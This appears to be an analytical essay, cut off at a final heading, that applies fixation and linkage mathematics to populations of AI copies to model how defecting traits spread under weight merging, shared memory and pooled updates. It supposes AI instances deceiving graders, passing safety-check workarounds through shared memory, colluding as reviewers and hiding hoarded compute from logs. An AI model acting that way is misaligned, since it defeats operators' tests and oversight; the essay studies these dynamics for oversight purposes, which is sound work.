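# How merging, shared memory and pooled training affect the spread of defecting traits among AI copies

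## AI copies as a population: variants, fixation and three kinds of exchange

Population genetics studies, mostly with mathematics, how inherited differences become common or rare over generations. The same mathematics applies to AI systems once operators make new copies from existing copies and the differences between copies pass to their successors. Suppose an operator runs a thousand copies of one AI model. Each copy is an instance, with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine behaviour) and any memory it has built up. The copies began identical, but one has since acquired a defecting trait, meaning a heritable disposition to pursue a goal against the one the population is meant to serve. For example, it might divert some of its computing time to a project the operator never asked for. Population genetics can be used to calculate how likely the trait is to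 vanish within a few rounds of copying or to end up in all thousand instances.

Heritability is the easiest condition to overlook. Many chat sessions start from one master file of weights, and the operator discards the session's state at the end, so an instance that goes wrong passes nothing on to later instances. The thousand copies evolve only if new instances inherit from old ones, for example because the operator saves an instance's retrained weights or gives its memory file to a successor. A lineage is a chain of instances in which each inherits from the one before. A thousand copies is a modest number. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report of running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026.

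### The odds for a single new variant

A variant is one of the alternative forms a heritable trait can take, here defecting or not defecting. Its copying advantage, written s, is the proportional difference in copying rate between carriers and non-carriers. At s = 0.01, a carrier leaves on average 1.01 copies for each one a non-carrier leaves, and at s = −0.01 it leaves 0.99.

A variant carried by a single instance can disappear by chance even if it has an advantage. Suppose the operator replaces all thousand instances each generation and picks a parent at random for each new one. The lone carrier then has about a 37% chance of leaving no copies, which would eliminate the variant. A 1% advantage lowers that chance only to about 36%. This kind of chance fluctuation, called drift, moves the variant's frequency up and down until the variant either disappears or reaches fixation, the point at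 which every member of the population carries it.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura found the probability of fixation by setting the steady push of selection against the noise of drift. If a fraction x of the population carries the variant, selection changes x by about sx(1 − x) per generation, while random sampling adds a variance of x(1 − x)/N in a population of N haploids. (Haploid organisms have one copy of each gene, which makes them the natural comparison for an instance with one set of weights.) Twice the first quantity divided by the second is 2Ns, whatever x happens to be. From a starting fraction p, the chance of fixation comes out as (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)). A single new variant starts at p = 1/N, so its chance u is

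u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gives the version of the formula for diploids. It has 4Ns in place of 2Ns because diploids have two copies of each gene. Kimura notes that the underlying result also covers haploid and asexual organisms.

For N = 1,000, the formula gives a fixation probability of about 2% at s = 0.01. As s approaches 0, the numerator and denominator both approach 0 and the probability approaches 1/N, or 0.1%, because without selection each instance is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole future population. At s = −0.01, the probability is about 4 in 100 billion.

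Population size affects these three cases very differently. A favoured variant's chance of fixation is close to 2s in any large population, so a variant with s = 0.01 has about a 2% chance among either a thousand instances or ten thousand. That is the chance per appearance, and a trait can appear more than once. After 35 independent appearances, the odds that at least one has gone to fixation are about even. *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) reviews models that multiply the rate at which variants arise by the chance that each one fixes, and a larger population gives variants more places to arise. A disfavoured variant's chance falls roughly exponentially as the population size, N, grows. Drift dominates only when s is roughly between −1/N and 1/N, the range that Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) treat as neutral in *From Bad to Good*.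 At s = −0.001, a defecting trait in the thousand-copy population still has a 0.03% chance of fixation, about a third of the neutral figure.

All of this assumes that copying is spread evenly, but an AI operator has no particular reason to spread it that way. Suppose the operator picks 100 instances each generation, largely at random with respect to the trait, and clones each one ten times. The population is still a thousand, but the number of copies per instance now has a variance of 9 instead of about 1. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a rule of thumb that a favoured variant's chance of fixation is 2s divided by that variance. The effective population size (Ne), the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift, falls to about 111. With Ne in place of N in the noise term, the formula becomes (1 − e^(−2sNe/N)) / (1 − e^(−2sNe)), and the three chances change as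 follows.

| Copying advantage s | Any instance may be a parent (Ne ≈ 1,000) | 100 parents, ten copies each (Ne ≈ 111) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2% | about 0.25% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| −0.01 | about 4 in 100 billion | about 1 in 3,700 |

The disfavoured trait is several million times more likely to take over when only a few instances are copied. How well selection removes a bad trait therefore depends far more on the number of instances that become parents than on the total number of instances.

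The formula also doesn't give the time to fixation. A neutral variant that does reach fixation takes around 2N generations in a haploid population, so 2,000 here, and a variant with a 1% advantage takes several hundred. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment, lasting months to a year, as a generation. By that definition, 2,000 generations would take at least five centuries, so fixation by drift is not a practical concern. If an operator restarted agents from one another every hour, 2,000 generations would take under three months. Strong selection makes fixation faster and more likely, and at s = 0.5 a single new variant has a better than even chance of reaching it. The values of s used here are illustrative, not measured, and the calculations assume that s stays constant from the variant's first appearance to its loss or fixation.

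### What the copying advantage measures

The number s is based on counts of copies, not on harm, so a trait that is terrible for the operator can have any value of s.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, defines an AI program's fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants, so usefulness affects fitness only through that allocation. Harris then shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of genuine capability, selection favours both deception and capability. A defecting trait that includes skill at impressing graders would have a positive selection coefficient *s* in such a population, because operators would choose to copy the AIs that carry it.

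Other defecting traits would be close to neutral. A disposition that stays dormant through testing and costs nothing in ordinary work gives an operator no reason to copy its carriers either more or less. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, raise a version of this worry about AI systems that humans breed deliberately: breeders have to judge complex systems by how they behave, which limits their ability to find rare catastrophic failures. (The philosopher Maarten Boudry had argued that Müller and colleagues overstate how near AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. That dispute is about timing, and the meaning of s does not depend on it.)

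A trait has a negative s if the effort it diverts visibly worsens output, or if operators test for the trait and delete its carriers. Purging is the removal of a trait by selection, including selection that operators impose. Imperfect tests can undermine purging, because a variant that defects but passes the test gains an advantage over one that fails. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this with bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

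The sign of s can also change with circumstances. In Lo and Zhao's model, an aligned instance spends a fraction of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed instance spends everything on its own replication. If the service takes up 1% of an aligned instance's resources and humans offer no reward for it, the self-directed instance has s of about 0.01 in a normal cycle. But if a shared failure then disables every instance, instances cannot restore themselves, and humans restore only those that helped them, the self-directed ones leave no descendants. Lo and Zhao find that when humans restore and reward both kinds indiscriminately, selection never favours alignment.

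The effects we should want from exchange depend on whether s is positive, zero or negative. A process that makes selection more effective will purge a defecting trait sooner if selection disfavours it, and spread the trait more reliably if selection favours it.

### How heritable information moves between instances

Exchange is any passage of heritable information between instances other than from parent to copy. Biology has three patterns to compare it with.

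In sexual reproduction, offspring inherit whole traits in new combinations. Each parent passes on a gene variant intact or not at all. This shuffling changes which variants occur together, but doesn't by itself make any of them more or less common.

Many biologists once assumed blending inheritance, in which offspring are the average of their parents. In 1867, Fleeming Jenkin used that assumption to argue against Darwin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006) describes his argument that blending would make a population uniform within a few generations, leaving no variation for selection to act on. A lone carrier's trait would be at half strength in its offspring, a quarter in the next generation and under a thousandth after ten. Gregor Mendel's discovery that heredity works through discrete units answered the objection for living things.

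The remaining kind of exchange is horizontal gene transfer, which occurs in bacteria. A bacterium can take up a resistance gene from an unrelated lineage and keep the rest of its genome. This adds a carrier without either cell dividing, so a trait can gain carriers even if its selection coefficient s is zero or negative.

**Weight merging** combines trained models by arithmetic on their parameters, most simply by averaging. The models need matching architectures and usually descend from a common base model. If one of ten parents has a weight change that produces a defecting trait, the average contains a tenth of that change, which is Jenkin's dilution in a single step. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, draws this parallel with blending but cautions that averaging weights does not average behaviour, because a network's output is not proportional to its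 weights. A tenth of the change might produce none of the defecting behaviour, or much more than a tenth of it.

Much of what an instance learns may sit in an adapter, a small set of extra weights (commonly LoRA) trained on top of a frozen base model. Operators can average adapters, which dilutes traits in the same way. They can also install one instance's adapter whole on another, which resembles horizontal transfer, or keep a library of adapters and give each new instance a fresh selection, which is closer to sexual reshuffling. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a report on an earlier paper by Müller and colleagues, compares adapters, merges and borrowed code to bacterial gene transfer. The comparison fits a borrowed adapter much better than it fits an average. If an adapter holds both a useful skill and a defecting trait, an operator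 who installs it for the skill also installs the trait.

**Shared memory** does not change the weights. Instances write text to a common store, such as notes on past tasks or advice about methods, and other instances later retrieve it as part of their input. A defecting trait can spread this way if it can be put into words. For example, an entry might recommend a way around a safety check and lead its readers to use that method and write similar entries. Each reader keeps its own weights and its other notes, so the process resembles horizontal transfer. The entry is not diluted in transfer, but a reader may ignore it or never retrieve it. Deleting the entry can remove the trait from a reader that has not stored the advice elsewhere, whereas a trait trained into the weights is harder to remove.

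In **pooled updates**, the operator collects transcripts and scores from many instances, or the weight changes computed from each instance's data. The operator then computes one change from the whole pool and applies it to weights that all the instances share. If every instance counts equally, a lone defector among a thousand contributes a thousandth of the update, and the process resembles blending. But a high-scoring defector contributes more if training favors high-scoring transcripts. Afterwards all the instances run on the same weights, including whatever part of the trait the update carried over, so selection between them has no weight differences to act on until new ones arise.

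### The baseline without exchange

Without exchange, each instance inherits everything from a single parent. Lo and Zhao's model works this way because its individuals reproduce asexually, and Harris lists the lack of communication between AIs as a limitation of his model. In such a population, the traits in a lineage are completely linked, so selection acts on them together.

The figure of 4 in 100 billion therefore applies only to a defecting trait that reduces its carrier's copying rate by 1% and arises in an otherwise ordinary instance. If the trait instead arises in an instance that has just acquired an unrelated 3% improvement in copying, the combination has a net advantage of about 2% and about a 4% chance of fixation. The defecting trait can then spread with the improvement, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Conversely, a defecting trait that would spread on its own can be lost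 because its lineage has some other fault.

Complete linkage also slows adaptation, because useful variants in separate lineages cannot come together in one descendant (the Fisher–Muller effect) and linked variants interfere with selection on one another (the Hill–Robertson effect). Under complete linkage, selection can remove the defecting trait only by removing the lineage that carries it, so the 3% improvement is lost too.

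## Theory: how exchange changes the fate of a single defecting trait

Exchange lets a trait move from the lineage where it arose into others, so selection no longer has to keep or discard whole lineages. Geneticists worked out the consequences mainly while trying to explain why so many organisms reproduce sexually. Their mathematics applies whether or not an operator would want the trait.

The main new quantity is the recombination rate, r, the chance per generation that exchange separates two traits carried together. Without exchange, r = 0. If each new instance has two parents and takes each adapter from one of them at random, two traits in different adapters have r = 0.5, while two traits in the same adapter still have r = 0. Because r depends on the pair of traits, a population with frequent exchange can still contain pairs that exchange never separates.

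### Useful variants that compete or combine

The geneticists R. A. Fisher, in 1930, and Hermann Muller, in 1932, gave nearly the same argument for the value of sex. To apply it to AI copies, suppose one instance acquires a better way of searching files, which raises its copying rate by 3%, and another acquires a better way of checking its own work, which raises its rate by 2%. Without exchange, both lineages grow at the expense of the rest until they are competing mainly with each other. The file-searching lineage then wins, and the checking method disappears unless a member of the winning lineage acquires it independently. With exchange, a single descendant can get both methods and outgrow all the others.

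Muller (1932), in *Some Genetic Aspects of Sex*, also gave a rough measure of the loss. It depends on the average share of the population that the eventual winning lineage makes up between one useful variant and the next. If that share is a tenth, evolution without sex runs at about a tenth of the speed, because nine out of ten useful variants arise in lineages that will die out.

*Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* (Neher, 2013) reviews models in which individuals occasionally mate and reshuffle many traits at once. In these models, this competition between useful variants stops once the mating rate exceeds roughly √(NUs²), where N is the population size, U is the rate at which each individual acquires useful variants, and s is the advantage each variant gives. If a population of 10,000 instances produces ten new useful variants per generation,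 each giving a 1% advantage, the threshold is about 0.03, so about one instance in thirty would have to exchange with another each generation. Below that rate, adding more instances speeds up improvement only slightly.

*Fixation Probability for Competing Selective Sweeps* (Yu, Etheridge and Cuthbertson, 2008) studies the case where a better variant appears while a weaker one is already spreading. The chance that both reach fixation depends on the population size multiplied by r. When that product is small, the chance can fall almost to zero, and when it is large, the two variants barely affect each other.

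In this argument, a defecting trait with a positive s is just another useful variant. Without exchange, it will often lose out to a real improvement in another lineage. Exchange lets a descendant carry both, so the two no longer have to compete. An operator who introduces exchange to pool improvements therefore also removes an obstacle to the defecting trait.

Exchange matters, though, only when traits occur together more or less often than chance would predict, a condition geneticists call linkage disequilibrium (Felsenstein, 1988, *Sex and the Evolution of Recombination*). Suppose a skill raises the copying rate by 1%, a defecting trait lowers it by 1%, and every instance has either both or neither. All instances then copy at practically the same rate, and selection on both traits stalls. Exchange produces instances with only the skill and instances with only the defecting trait, so selection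 can act on each trait separately. If the traits were already independent, exchange would form as many pairs as it broke up and have no effect.

In a finite population, new variants are almost never distributed independently of each other at first. If two variants arise in the same generation among a thousand instances, there is a 99.9% chance that they arise in different instances. An infinite population would contain every combination from the start, which is why Felsenstein attributes the Fisher–Muller effect to chance in finite populations.

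### Interference as a smaller population

The Fisher–Muller argument is about useful variants in different lineages. *The effect of linkage on limits to artificial selection* (Hill and Robertson, 1966) looked more generally at how selection on one variant affects the fate of another. Hill and Robertson simulated two favoured variants in small populations, usually with 400 runs for each setting. Neither variant affected the other's value. Selection on one never significantly raised the other's chance of fixation, and in many settings it lowered that chance.

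In their explanation, a strongly favoured variant, B, starts in only a few individuals but is almost certain to spread through the whole population. If nothing separates B from neighbouring variants, a less strongly favoured variant, A, can survive only in individuals that also have B. A's fate then depends on the few individuals that carry B at the start, however large the whole population is. In a group that small, drift easily outweighs a modest advantage. This is why geneticists often describe Hill–Robertson interference as a reduction in the effective population size, Ne.

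Harmful variants have the same effect, which in their case is called background selection. Suppose copying introduces faults at random, each fault reduces its carrier's fitness by 5%, and new faults appear at a rate of 0.115 per instance per generation. Neher gives the number of fault-free individuals in such a population as N·e^(−U/s), where U is now the rate of new faults and s is the reduction in fitness from each one. For a thousand instances, that is about 100. Selection gradually removes the other 900 lines, so the whole future population descends from those 100.

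Now let a defecting trait appear in one instance at random. Nine times out of ten it appears in an instance whose line is on its way out. In the remaining case it has to make its way in what is effectively a population of 100. The formula used earlier for uneven copying covers this too:

u = (1 − e^(−2sNe/N)) / (1 − e^(−2sNe))

With N = 1,000, the chances of fixation are as follows.

| Copying advantage s | Free exchange (Ne = 1,000) | Interference (Ne = 100) |
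|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2% | about 0.23% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| −0.01 | about 4 in 100 billion | about 0.03% |

Free exchange strengthens selection both for and against a trait. It makes the favoured trait more than eight times as likely to reach fixation, and the disfavoured trait millions of times less likely to. Under interference, a trait with s = 0.01 is about seven times as likely to reach fixation as one with s = −0.01. Under free exchange, the ratio is several hundred million.

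*Fluctuations in fitness distributions and the effects of weak linked selection* (2012) derives the same pattern differently, using a correction term that grows with the variation in fitness across the population. This term lowers the chance of fixation for a favoured variant, raises it for a disfavoured one, which may happen to occur alongside unusually beneficial variants, and leaves it at 1/N for a neutral one.

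The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the reduced Ne is an approximation. According to *Interference limits resolution of selection pressures from linked neutral diversity* (2013), it becomes exact for neutral variation only as selection against the faults becomes very strong compared with drift. The approximation fails when many weakly selected variants are present at once. Neher objects to treating the effect as stronger drift because drift is a fresh draw every generation, whereas a trait that lands in a good lineage stays in it for many generations, so its luck persists and its frequency swings more widely. *Genetic Draft and Quasi-Neutrality in Large Facultatively Sexual Populations* (2011) adds that different questions and time scales require different values of Ne.

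In one set of Hill and Robertson's simulations without recombination, a strongly favoured neighbour cut the effective strength of selection on the weaker variant to between 24% and 56% of its normal value, depending on how strongly selection favoured the weaker variant. So no single Ne was right for every trait, even within one simulated population. The tenfold reduction in the table is also larger than any in those simulations, and it depends on the assumed supply of faults.

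A fairly small amount of exchange can remove most of the interference between two variants. In Hill and Robertson's simulations, the chance of fixation recovered roughly in proportion to Nr/(1 + Nr), once their formula is put into haploid terms. For a thousand instances, r = 0.001 would restore about half of the chance lost to linkage, and r = 0.01 about nine-tenths. The relation held less well when selection very strongly favoured the neighbouring variant. Neher's threshold of about 0.03 suggests that a population with many variants under selection needs more exchange. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* notes that even in sexual populations, linked selection raises the fixation probability of harmful mutations and lowers that of beneficial ones.

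### Muller's ratchet

The hundred fault-free instances in the example can also be lost by chance. If each one either leaves no descendants or picks up a fault, every remaining instance has at least one fault. Without exchange, no later instance can be free of faults unless a chance change exactly reverses one. The instances with one fault can then be lost in the same way, and then those with two. Muller described this in 1964 as a kind of ratchet. Felsenstein classes it as a variant of the Fisher–Muller effect, because exchange between two instances with different faults can produce an instance with neither.

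A defecting trait that slightly harms its carriers could be one of the faults that accumulate this way. Operators can fix this by restoring an archived copy of the weights, which organisms can't do, but only if somebody notices the decline and the archived copy is older than the trait.

### A costly trait attached to an improvement

The reduced-Ne calculation averages over all the other traits that a defecting trait might appear alongside. Hitchhiking occurs when those other traits are unusually beneficial. For example, one instance in a population of 10,000 might acquire an improvement that raises its fitness by 0.05 while carrying a defecting trait that lowers it by 0.01.

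On its own, the defecting trait would have no realistic chance of fixation, since the formula gives a probability with 88 zeros after the decimal point. Without exchange, however, selection acts on the defecting trait and the improvement as a pair, which has a net advantage of 0.04 and a nearly 8% chance of fixation. If the pair becomes fixed, every instance has the defecting trait, and no instances without it remain for selection to favor. The improvement alone would have had a chance of a little over 9%, so the defecting trait only slightly reduces its chance.

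Exchange gives the improvement a way out. A variant with advantage s needs around ln(N)/s generations to become common, which for this pair is 9.2/0.04, or about 230. If exchange separates the two traits with probability r each generation, the share of lines in which they stay together throughout is about e^(−230r). The share falls to 37% when r = s/ln N, here about 0.004, and to 1% when r = 0.02. Once r is well above 0.004, then, the improvement usually sheds the trait while it is still spreading. (Neher uses ln(Ns)/s for the time, which would put the threshold nearer 0.007.)

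That calculation leaves out the defecting trait's own disadvantage. Because of this disadvantage, a copy of the improvement without the trait spreads faster than the two together, and one such copy may be enough to displace the pair. *Adaptive gene introgression after secondary contact* (Uecker, Setter and Hermisson, 2014) models a related case, in which a cross between two species brings in a useful gene along with harmful ones. A harmful gene can spread to the whole population with the useful one if the net advantage of the combination exceeds r. It does not if recombination produces a combination without the harmful gene and that combination survives its first generations, because it then outcompetes the original.

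The same reasoning gives an estimate for the AI example. When the pair makes up a fraction x of the population, exchange with non-carriers produces about Nr·x(1 − x) clean copies per generation. Selection meanwhile raises x by 0.04x(1 − x) per generation, so exchange produces about Nr/0.04, or 250,000r, clean copies over the whole spread. Most of these die out by chance. A clean copy has about a 10% chance of founding a lasting line if it appears early, when nearly all its rivals lack the improvement, and about a 2% chance if it appears late, when its only advantage is the saved 1%. The average over the spread is about 4%, which gives around 10,000r lasting clean lines and a probability of about e^(−10,000r) that there are none.

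| r | Copies of the improvement still carrying the trait after 230 generations (ignoring its cost) | Chance that no clean line ever takes hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | nearly 100% | about 90% |
| 0.0001 | about 98% | about 37% |
| 0.001 | about 79% | under 0.01% |
| 0.004 | about 40% | practically zero |
| 0.02 | about 1% | practically zero |

The two columns describe different kinds of protection. At r = 0.001, selection will almost certainly purge the defecting trait eventually, but only after most instances have carried it. A clean line that starts late, with a 1% edge over the pair, can take about 900 generations to become the majority. If operators restart agents from one another every hour, the trait stays in most of the population for more than a month. If a generation is a yearly training cycle, the wait is about 900 years, too long for eventual purging to be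 useful. An operator who wants to keep the trait from ever becoming common needs an r well above 0.004, roughly forty times the rate at which eventual purging becomes likely.

Exchange can also help a defecting trait survive. If a defecting trait with a positive s arises in an instance with a serious fault, the fault would normally eliminate the trait, but exchange can move it into a healthy instance.

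Harmful variants seem to hitchhike in nature, even with regular sexual reproduction. Chun and Fay (2011), in *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome*, examined stretches of the human genome with signs of a recent sweep by a favoured variant. Those stretches had fewer neutral variants than the rest of the genome but about as many harmful ones, which matched simulations in which favoured variants carry some nearby harmful variants along. This evidence is indirect because it relies on inferring past sweeps from present-day genomes. Researchers have tested the effects of sex on selection more directly in yeast.

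With AI copies, the hard part is knowing r between the skill and the defecting trait, because an operator may not know whether fine-tuning put both in the same adapter.

### Tests that reward the wrong trait

Since exchange strengthens selection in either direction, its effect on a defecting trait depends largely on what the operators' tests select for. Suppose carriers of the trait are 2% better at impressing graders, and so are copied 2% more often, while a separate safety test catches and deletes some of them each generation. If the test catches 1% of carriers, s is about 0.01, and the trait takes over a population of a thousand about 2% of the time with free exchange and 0.23% of the time under the interference described above. If the test catches 3%, s is about −0.01, and a takeover is practically impossible with free exchange but has a 0.03% chance under interference. Exchange therefore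 favors the trait when the test catches 1% of carriers and helps the operator when it catches 3%.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of models under imperfect tests. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has an alignment signal, which the test measures, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. A deceptive belief has a positive signal and a negative value. Models that score better leave more copies, and in the simpler versions of the simulation every copy is exact.

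Test quality mattered most. When signal and value were unrelated, deceptive beliefs rose from 25% of the starting pool to about 35% of the beliefs in the final models. No deceptive beliefs remained when the two were perfectly correlated. Even at a correlation of 0.8, which would make an excellent test, the deceptive beliefs that became fixed varied from run to run.

The strength of selection made surprisingly little difference in these runs. Eicher attributes the outcome mainly to drift and starting conditions, which makes sense for a population without exchange. When models are copied exactly, selection acts on whole models, so copying a model with a high average score also copies its deceptive beliefs.

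Eicher then let copies randomly replace some of their beliefs with new ones. Under the strongest selection, test scores rose from about 0.70 to 0.96. But as selection got stronger, the average true value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083. With more variation to work on, selection got better at producing what the test measured. Eicher did not simulate exchange between models. Exchange would also add variation, by recombining existing beliefs, so it could plausibly have the same effect, though the simulations don't establish this.

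In a version of Eicher's setup with separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, a starting pool with 10% of its beliefs from the deceptive cluster led to final populations in which 32% of beliefs were deceptive. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 10% counts draws from one cluster, while the 32% counts any belief with a positive signal and a negative value, and the other clusters can supply some of those too. When half of the pool came from the deceptive cluster, the final figure was 55%, a much smaller rise. The setup does clearly show how a test can fail to separate deceptive beliefs from benign ones. Eicher gave both clusters the same average signal, so the test favoured both over neutral beliefs and had no systematic way of preferring the benign ones.

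Among the remedies Eicher tested, a steadily improving evaluator cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Combining both with random replacement of beliefs cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without significantly lowering test scores. These are abstract simulations without language models, so the percentages don't show how large the effects would be in real systems.

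### Assumptions that AI copies may break

The calculations assume that an instance either has a trait or lacks it, and that exchange passes the trait on whole. Adapters and memory entries can come close to this, but averaged weights do not, because a merge can leave every instance with a weakened version of the trait, and then r has no clear meaning. The calculations also assume that exchange only rearranges existing traits without adding carriers, so a trait that gains carriers by contact needs a different model.

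Another assumption is that variation is blind, meaning that variants arise regardless of whether they would help their carriers. Training isn't blind. If the same flawed reward pushes many instances towards the same defecting trait, the trait may start in fifty of a thousand instances rather than one. At s = 0.01 with free exchange, its chance of fixation is then about 63% instead of 2%. Exchange need not be blind either. An operator may install only the adapters that score well, and an agent may choose what it writes to a shared memory. If the operator knows which component causes the defection, they can leave it out in one step, without any selection.

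The models also hold s fixed. Neher's review explicitly leaves out cases in which a variant's advantage depends on how common it is. Uecker and colleagues assume that each harmful gene does the same harm whatever other genes accompany it, which rules out traits that work only in combination. A defecting trait might have an advantage while it is rare and nobody is looking for it, then a disadvantage once operators discover it and change their tests. Free exchange would speed up both its spread and its later decline. Whether the operators benefited overall would depend on how many instances had the trait, and what they had done with it, by the time s changed sign.

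## Theory: defection that depends on several traits together

In the models so far, each trait had the same effect regardless of which other traits accompanied it, but some kinds of defection need more than one trait. Suppose an operator has instances review one another's work, and a few are disposed to give fellow defectors high marks. They can do this only if they can recognise each other by some other trait, such as an odd turn of phrase in their reports, and that phrase is useful only if some reviewer rewards it.

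Biologists call this arrangement a greenbeard. It is a gene, or a group of genes inherited together, that gives its carriers a detectable marker and makes them treat others with the marker differently. Gardner, in *The greenbeard effect*, traces the idea to a 1960s thought experiment by W. D. Hamilton. Richard Dawkins later named it after an imagined gene that makes its carriers grow a green beard and be kind to others who have one. A few real cases exist, mostly in microbes, but Gardner and West (2010), in *Greenbeards*, describe one in the red fire ant. Workers with one version of the gene Gp-9 can smell whether a prospective queen carries that version too, and they decapitate her if she doesn't.

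Hamilton thought a greenbeard might need "something like a supergene" (quoted in *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta*). A supergene is a block of genes that reproduction rarely breaks up. Exchange breaks up such blocks, so it ought to hinder defection that depends on several traits together.

### Epistasis and linkage disequilibrium

Suppose an instance with neither of the two parts copies at a rate of 1, an instance with only one part at 0.99, and an instance with both at 1.05. If the parts acted independently, their effects would multiply, and an instance with both would copy at about 0.98. The difference between 0.98 and 1.05 is due to epistasis, which means that one trait's effect depends on which other traits accompany it. *Bistability in two-locus models with selection, mutation, and recombination* (Park and Krug, 2010) analyses this extreme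 form, in which each part slows copying on its own but speeds it up when the other is present.

The usual measure of linkage disequilibrium, D, is the actual frequency of the pair minus the frequency that chance alone would give:

D = f(AB) − f(A) × f(B)

Here f(AB) is the fraction of instances with both parts, and f(A) and f(B) are the fractions with each part, with or without the other. If 1% of instances have both parts and no instance has just one, D is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. Epistasis and linkage disequilibrium can each exist without the other, because epistasis depends on what the traits do and linkage disequilibrium depends on which instances have them.

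Exchange with random partners erodes D at a fixed rate. Leave selection aside for a moment. A fraction 1 − r of new instances inherit A and B (or their absence) from the same parent, so f(AB) of these have both parts. The other fraction, r, inherit from two different parents, so f(A) × f(B) of these have both. The new frequency of the pair is therefore (1 − r)f(AB) + r·f(A)f(B). Subtracting f(A)f(B), which exchange doesn't alter, gives

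D′ = (1 − r)D

At r = 0.5, the association halves every generation and falls to about a thousandth of its starting value after ten generations. At r = 0.05 it takes about 14 generations to halve, and at r = 0.01 about 69. The pair can spread only if selection rebuilds the association faster than exchange reduces it.

### When a rare pair can spread

Take a pair with copying advantage s over instances that have neither part, and suppose it is so rare that its carriers only ever exchange with such instances. Each carrier leaves 1 + s copies for every one that a non-carrier leaves, and a fraction 1 − r of those copies still have both parts. The number of intact pairs therefore changes by a factor of (1 + s)(1 − r) per generation. It grows only if

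(1 + s)(1 − r) > 1, which means r < s/(1 + s)

For s = 0.05, r must be below about 0.048. Park and Krug reach the same threshold as a necessary condition for a population without the pair to remain without it. They credit James Crow and Motoo Kimura with an early version from 1965.

The table applies the condition to an operator who keeps A and B in separate adapters. Some new instances have two parents and take each adapter from one of them at random. The rest are plain copies.

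| Share of new instances with two parents | r | Growth per generation of a pair with s = 0.05 | Advantage the pair needs to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | × 0.525 | over 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.05 | × 0.998 | over 5.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.025 | × 1.024 | over 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.005 | × 1.045 | over 0.5% |

With full exchange, a pair of traits has to more than double its carriers' copying rate to spread when it is rare. Exchange gives no such protection against a single defecting trait with a positive s.

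Simulations show an equally sharp effect for larger combinations. *FFPopSim* (2012) describes a program for simulating large populations and includes an example in which four mutations together give a 1% advantage but intermediate combinations do worse than the original. When mutations are uncommon, a population is essentially unable to acquire all four once the total recombination rate exceeds that advantage.

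The same barrier also blocks useful combinations of traits. *Multidimensional epistasis and the transitory advantage of sex* (2014) finds that recombining populations improve faster at first but then get trapped, while populations without recombination slowly catch up and overtake them. An operator who relies on frequent exchange to break up pairs of traits that cause defection will probably also lose some skills that depend on several traits together.

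### Where the protection weakens

The condition assumes that a carrier's exchange partners have neither part. If a partner has both, exchange leaves the pair intact. If carriers make a fraction a of their exchanges with fellow carriers, exchange splits pairs at the lower rate r(1 − a). With s = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the pair can then spread once a exceeds about 0.905. Self-fertilising organisms are an extreme example of exchange between matching partners. *Mating system and speciation I* finds that a high rate of self-fertilisation makes recombination ineffective and two-part combinations more stable.

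The defectors who mark each other's work could produce this condition themselves. If carriers have raised one another's scores and the operator combines only the highest-scoring instances, carriers will tend to be combined with carriers. Grouping exchange by team would have a similar effect if copies of the same instance work together.

Protection also weakens as the parts become common. A tendency to hoard computing time and a method of hiding it from the logs could form a pair in which neither part raises the copying rate alone. With the rates given earlier, an instance copies at 1 with neither part, 0.99 with one and 1.05 with both. Adding A to an instance that has B therefore raises its copying rate by 0.06, while adding A to an instance without B lowers it by 0.01. If exchange is frequent enough that the parts occur together only by chance, and a fraction p of instances have each part,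 A is favoured on average when 0.06p > 0.01(1 − p), or when p exceeds one in seven. Beyond that point, selection makes both parts more common even at r = 0.5. Park and Krug call this situation bistability. Above a critical recombination rate, the population can settle with the pair either rare or dominant, depending on the starting frequencies.

A steady supply of new parts can remove the safe state, in which the pair stays rare. In one of Park and Krug's worked examples, the pair copies two-thirds faster than the original type, which puts the simple threshold at r = 0.4. But mutation also creates or destroys each part with a probability of 1% per generation, so the safe state is stable only above r ≈ 0.965. Even free shuffling, at r = 0.5, would not keep the pair rare permanently. Training that keeps producing the same parts in many instances could have this effect.

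For greenbeards, s depends on how common the carriers are. Gardner and West give the net advantage of a helping greenbeard as p(b − c), where p is the frequency of carriers, b is the benefit to an instance that receives help and c is the cost to the instance that gives it. If b = 0.11 and c = 0.01, the advantage is 0.05 when half the population are carriers but only 0.001 when 1% are. At 1%, an r of 0.001 is enough to stop the spread. A reviewer that favours fellow defectors therefore gains very little while defectors are rare, unless the operator happens to group carriers together.

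Exchange also produces instances that use the phrase and receive the high marks but don't favour anyone. Biologists call these falsebeards. They avoid the cost c, so they outcompete instances with both traits, and the favouring disappears. Gardner considers this the main reason to expect greenbeards to be rare, and expects them to be relatively more common in asexual organisms. AI copies that inherit only from their own lineage would resemble asexual organisms in this respect.

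### Parts that were harmless apart

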